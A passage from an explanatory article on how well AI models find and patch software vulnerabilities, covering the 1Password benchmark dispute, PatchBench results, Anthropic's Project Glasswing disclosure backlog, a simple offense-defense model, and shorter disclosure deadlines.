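| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Trail of Bits replied in September with a post titled "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Trail of Bits objected that some prompts called for the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models ran only at default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 percent) blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw.

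The 86 percent and the 26.0 percent can both be right. A patch only had to stop one known attack to count toward the 86 percent, while the 26.0 percent includes only patches that closed every known route to the flaw without affecting the rest of the program. The patch that limits the photo viewer to 5,000 pixels would pass the first test and fail the second. According to Wheeler, Trail of Bits itself says that 86 percent is far too high as a measure of repair.

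One of the six flaws, in the Spring AI framework, illustrates the difference. The program passed users' text to an evaluator that could run it as code. The proper fix is to switch to a restricted evaluator. Both models often tried instead to neutralize certain characters in the text, which may stop the supplied attack but leaves the unsafe evaluator in place for another attack to exploit. 1Password found this kind of weakness in more than a third of the patches it had classed as removing the flaw.

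The objection to the prompts is a good one, because the 26.0 percent is an average over a mix of good and bad instructions that the researchers chose. A developer who gives accurate instructions should expect a better result, though how much better is unclear. 1Password reports a success rate of 31 percent with correct guidance and 15 percent with incorrect guidance, but flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile but detailed critique, cites 65.0 and 15.2 percent from the full paper. 1Password updated its material in October, and the two figures for correct guidance may cover different sets of prompts. 1Password now acknowledges in its summary that the study's constraints may have held the models back.

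The grading had problems too. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and flyingpenguin reports that the grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9 percent of the time. For the Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail, the models graded patches as if the kernel developers' first fix were correct, but that fix contained a small error, which the developers soon repaired. The models reproduced the error in 248 patches and flagged it in 24 when grading. They also accepted many Chrome patches that had only moved the flaw to another part of the code.

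These grading errors inflate the models' scores, while the bad prompts lower them. Nobody has regraded all the patches under fair conditions, so the 26.0 percent is a poor estimate that could be too high or too low. The study also doesn't compare the models with human developers. The Copy Fail episode shows that experienced developers get complex patches wrong too, but one case can't establish how often.

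Both sides had some stake in the argument. The FLAWED paper criticizes two patches from Patch the Planet, a project in which Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the project proposed 64 code changes in its first week. 1Password was using the FLAWED paper to launch a new research group. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) notes that the paper's authors had all recently worked for Trail of Bits. Hussain, another former employee, criticizes the paper for overlooking most earlier research on AI patching.

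### Measuring both on the same patches

Some of that research checks both whether a patch blocks the input that triggers a flaw and whether it fully repairs the flaw, which neither side in the dispute did on the same patches. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ projects. The researchers put old flaws back into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code so that a model couldn't repeat a fix it remembered. This was a concern because, on an older set of flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely resembled the developers' own.

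For each flaw, the researchers used fuzzing to produce more inputs that triggered it, along with harmless inputs that the program should handle normally. A patch had to stop all the harmful inputs, pass the project's tests, and give the same results on the harmless inputs as a reference patch the researchers had checked by hand.

| System | Stopped the original PoV | Stopped the related inputs too | Fully repaired the flaw |
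|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Codex's patches stopped nearly every PoV but fully repaired only about three in five flaws. The three AIxCC systems did worse than the general coding agents, even though Shen and colleagues ran them with current models. Their designs made up for weaknesses in older models but now restrict newer ones. For example, one of the agents in Atlantis can change only one function per patch.

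The most common failure was a check added near the crash that stopped the PoV but missed other ways to reach the same flaw. Shen and colleagues give an earlier example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list, but in one situation it didn't. Another part of mruby then tried to read a list that wasn't there. An agent added a check where the crash occurred but didn't change the compiler. The original PoV stopped working, but a similar operation on arrays still crashed. If the first argument was a list, mruby treated it as the whole set of arguments and silently computed the wrong answer.

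PatchBench is harder than ordinary repair work because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose proper fix was outside the functions in the stack trace. Only 92 of the 300 flaws in the older set met that condition, so the 59.2 percent figure is probably too low for a typical flaw. For the flaws in the benchmark, it is slightly too high, because a manual review found that 7.1 percent of the Codex patches that had passed every test still left part of the cause in place.

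Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw made little difference, bringing the Codex result only to 61.5 percent. For 67 of the 213 flaws, all 11 agents failed. Better checking might help more, but the strictest test in PatchBench requires an existing correct patch to compare against. A developer with a new flaw can only compare the patched program with the vulnerable one and decide which differences are intentional.

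## Whether fixes arrive before attacks

A correct patch protects users only after they install it. Suppose a scanner finds the missing length check in the photo viewer. Someone has to confirm the flaw and report it to the viewer's maintainers, the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainers have to accept a patch and release a new version, and then each user has to install it. An attacker who knows about the flaw can exploit it throughout this process, and for much longer on machines that nobody updates.

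People who find a vulnerability usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainers privately and publish the details only after a fix or a set deadline.

### Where the flaws wait

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed counts for Project Glasswing, covering each stage of its work on open-source software. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, and the company had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws.

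Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step, but there are also delays after a flaw is confirmed. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Some of the others duplicate known flaws, and Anthropic lacks the capacity to report many of the rest. Anthropic sent its other reports to maintainers without outside review.

The backlog has grown since the first count in May, which Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and the dashboard of the time recorded.

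| | May 22 | November 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |

The models produced about 28 new candidate vulnerabilities for every new patch. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through the backlog at its pace until then. The number of unreported candidates has since risen by half, although many may not need a report.

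Maintainers have patched about 12 percent of the reported flaws. Many of the reports are recent, but that explains only part of the low share. The 1,596 reports in the May count were all more than five months old by November 2. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 39 percent of them. The true maximum may be slightly higher, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and probably misses some patches that projects release without announcing them.

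Maintainers also have many other reports to deal with. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once (Axios, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern (Zorz, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026). Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

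### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

VulnCheck used Anthropic's public ledger to put the number of fixes at 217 instead of 629, and wrote that this looked like a staggering failure. A new entry in the ledger contains only a date and a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that will let Anthropic prove later what it had found without revealing the flaw now. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the project's name appears only when the disclosure window closes.

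KIberblick compared the two figures and found that 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", while 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched. The figures most likely differ because Anthropic marks a ledger entry as fixed only once it can reveal the flaw, which may be weeks after the patch. The two records agree closely on the number of reports. A breakdown in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) implies 5,083 reports in the ledger, four fewer than on the dashboard.

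The dashboard's figure of 629 is probably the better count of patches. VulnCheck found 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. It also reported that Anthropic had recorded only 15 new fixes since September, but the dashboard's count had risen by 208 from the 421 patches it showed when Garrity checked it that month.

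Neither number includes fixes that Glasswing's partner companies make in their own software. The dashboard covers only flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects, and a company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without telling anyone. The partners' fixes could well outnumber the public ones. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

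Companies can fix their own code faster because they employ the people who maintain it. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in seven months of Glasswing. Outsiders can't check most of these figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would endanger users, but Anthropic could publish more about those that companies have already fixed.

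### Sending fewer reports

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, ran a pilot in which they checked the findings more thoroughly before sending them. They used MDASH, a scanner from a Microsoft team that includes several members of Team Atlanta, the AIxCC winner, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). The pilot cut thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026).

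GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix. They spent about two days on each project, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes were in official releases, so ordinary users could not yet install the other 41.

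Two other small efforts had similar results. Microsoft researchers sent 59 checked reports to the Linux kernel project, which accepted fixes for 38 (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). KIberblick, which also runs its own scanner, reports that projects have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings, all of which it checked before sending.

These shares are far above Glasswing's 12 percent, and the careful checking probably explains part of the difference. But the comparison is unfair to Glasswing because the pilot's six projects are well known and had all received money from a GitHub security fund. The approach would also be hard to scale up. At two days per project, the same team would need more than five working years to cover the 680 projects that have received Glasswing reports.

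### A simple model of the balance

The offense-defense balance is how far a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. For software flaws, a simple model needs only two numbers. Let *d* be the share of the flaws attackers would find that defenders find too. Let *f* be the share of those that defenders fix in time, meaning that users have installed the patch before an attacker strikes. Attackers then keep this share of their flaws:

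1 − *d* × *f*

Suppose defenders find 80 percent of the flaws, so *d* = 0.8. If they fix 12 percent of those in time, attackers can still use 90 percent of all the flaws. If they fix 90 percent in time, attackers can still use 28 percent. These numbers are illustrative, though the 12 percent matches Glasswing's patched share. That share will rise as maintainers get to recent reports, but it includes patches that many users haven't installed and perhaps some that don't fully work.

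The two shares multiply, so improving one does little while the other is low. With *f* at 0.12, a scanner that found every flaw would still leave 88 percent of them open to attackers, compared with 10 percent if *f* were 0.9. Faster repair and installation would therefore probably help defenders more at present than better scanners would.

Some flaws are more useful to attackers than others, but the model treats them all the same. Defenders who fix the most dangerous flaws first will do better than the model predicts.

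### Does more searching favor defenders?

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens as both sides put more effort into a conflict. In its model of attacks on software, more effort helps attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra searching gives attackers more unfixed flaws to use. As both search more thoroughly, defenders eventually find nearly every flaw that attackers do.

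A simplified model shows how much the benefit of finding flaws depends on repair. Suppose attackers and defenders each independently find a share *p* of all flaws, and defenders repair a share *f* of the flaws they find. Defenders will then have found a share *p* of the flaws that attackers know about and repaired a share *p* × *f* of them, which leaves attackers with *p* × (1 − *p* × *f*) of all flaws.

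| Share each side finds | Left for attackers if defenders fix all they find in time | Left for attackers if defenders fix 12% in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 47% |
| 90% | 9% | 80% |

With perfect repair, the attackers' share peaks at 25 percent and then falls, as expected from Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. But if repair is so slow that defenders fix in time fewer than half of the flaws they find, the share keeps rising. Better AI could therefore make software safer in the long run and still help attackers for years.

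Assuming that attackers and defenders search independently is probably too pessimistic. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders who search first will already know about most of the flaws attackers could find. But developers keep introducing flaws in new code, so the total number falls only if defenders remove them faster than they are added.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses three examples to show that data and mathematical models can inform debates about whether AI favors attackers or defenders, even though nobody can predict a technology's future with certainty. Considering separate examples is useful because AI's effect depends on the application. A better scanner helps both sides, whereas automatic updates mostly help defenders.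 However, data from before 2022 may be a poor guide to how quickly attackers can now find a flaw or turn a patch into an exploit.

### Advantages on each side

Defenders have some advantages. The owner of a program can scan it before release, when attackers can't yet use its flaws and fixing them requires no disclosure or update. The owner also has the source code and the tests, and one patch protects everyone who installs it. Defenders are already removing many old flaws. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

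Defenders have to close every hole in a program and an attacker needs only one, which is the traditional argument that attackers have the advantage. But a break-in usually takes more than one step. An intruder who takes over a photo viewer may still need a password to reach anything valuable, and the activity may show up in a log. Anthropic recommends measures like passwords and logging partly because they work even when a patch is late.

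More worrying for defenders, a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. An attacker who compares the old and new versions of the photo viewer can see the added length check and infer that older copies lack it. This used to take skill and time, but Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working exploits, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Open-source projects often publish the change before the release that contains it, so a fast patch can briefly increase the risk to users who can't install it yet.

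Many users take a long time to install updates, and some devices never get them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that Moody's had found exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. AI can write a patch in minutes, but a hospital may still have to test it and find a time to restart its machines.

Attackers can also experiment more freely because a failed attack does them little harm, while a defensive agent that makes a mistake can shut down the system it is meant to protect. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to favor attackers in the short term because autonomous defenses aren't mature enough to rely on (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

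### What attackers have done so far

VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let people read its database without logging in. VulnCheck takes the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

The figure could equally mean the program is working. A CVE credited to Anthropic is a flaw that a defender found and reported, often with a patch available, so it is a less attractive target than one nobody knows about. Some of the CVEs are also recent, and investigators don't detect every attack. The figure is good evidence that publishing these flaws has not led to a wave of known attacks. It doesn't show what attackers would have done with the same flaws if they had found them first, or how many other flaws they have found with their own tools.

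The NCSC's evidence covers attackers' use of AI more generally. In September it had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the record number of patches. On November 24 it reported a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across sectors, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The rise began in September, and the NCSC attributed it to attack frameworks that run on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones.

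Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, though, that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. The agents found flaws such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, which might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thinks standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it has seen.

This is strong evidence that AI already helps attackers work faster and more cheaply, but weak evidence about whether defenders find and patch new flaws before attackers exploit them, since a tool that repairs source code can't do much about a password left on a public server. The NCSC can also count only the attacks it learns of. The current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so the count could be missing a quieter attacker with a zero-day.

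### Staged access and shorter deadlines

One response is to give defenders the strongest models first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that Anthropic later extended access to about 150 other organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic argued in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that early access would give the most important defenders an advantage.

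In the simple model, a head start raises *f*, because defenders can install patches before attackers have an equally good scanner. But Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon, so the advantage is temporary. It also goes mainly to the organizations that Anthropic selects, and a small company outside the program gets no help with its own code. Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, restricting it does little to hold attackers back. Judging by the partners' results, I think the head start is still worth having, but much of its value for open-source software is being lost while reports wait for a patch.

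Another response is to shorten the deadlines. Anthropic has given maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for all others, for reports sent from January 1, 2027. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. The seven-day limit for flaws already under attack stays the same. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, and the new deadlines don't apply to findings without human review, such as those from OSS Scanner.

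The argument for the change is that flaws no longer stay secret for long. Anthropic reports that different people and models increasingly find the same ones. Garrity found 18 cases in which a project had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, and an attacker could have found those flaws too. VulnCheck also cites the rise in ledger duplicates from two to 1,670, but this is poor evidence of rediscovery because Anthropic uses the label "duplicate" when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug.

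The argument against a deadline is that it doesn't give maintainers more time to work. If a volunteer can't fix the photo viewer in 30 days, publishing the flaw exposes it to attackers before users can patch it. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure and promises to include a patch where possible and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. It said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which is within the new limit. But maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 such flaws by then, so the average presumably left out the slow ones.

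Shorter deadlines make the most sense for companies with paid security staff, who can move a serious flaw to the top of the list. For volunteer projects, they will help only if the reports come with patches that maintainers can check quickly. Anthropic has serious reports that are already past the 90-day limit, and it is giving those maintainers 30 more days before it publishes. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already gone unfixed for more than three times as long as the new deadline allows.
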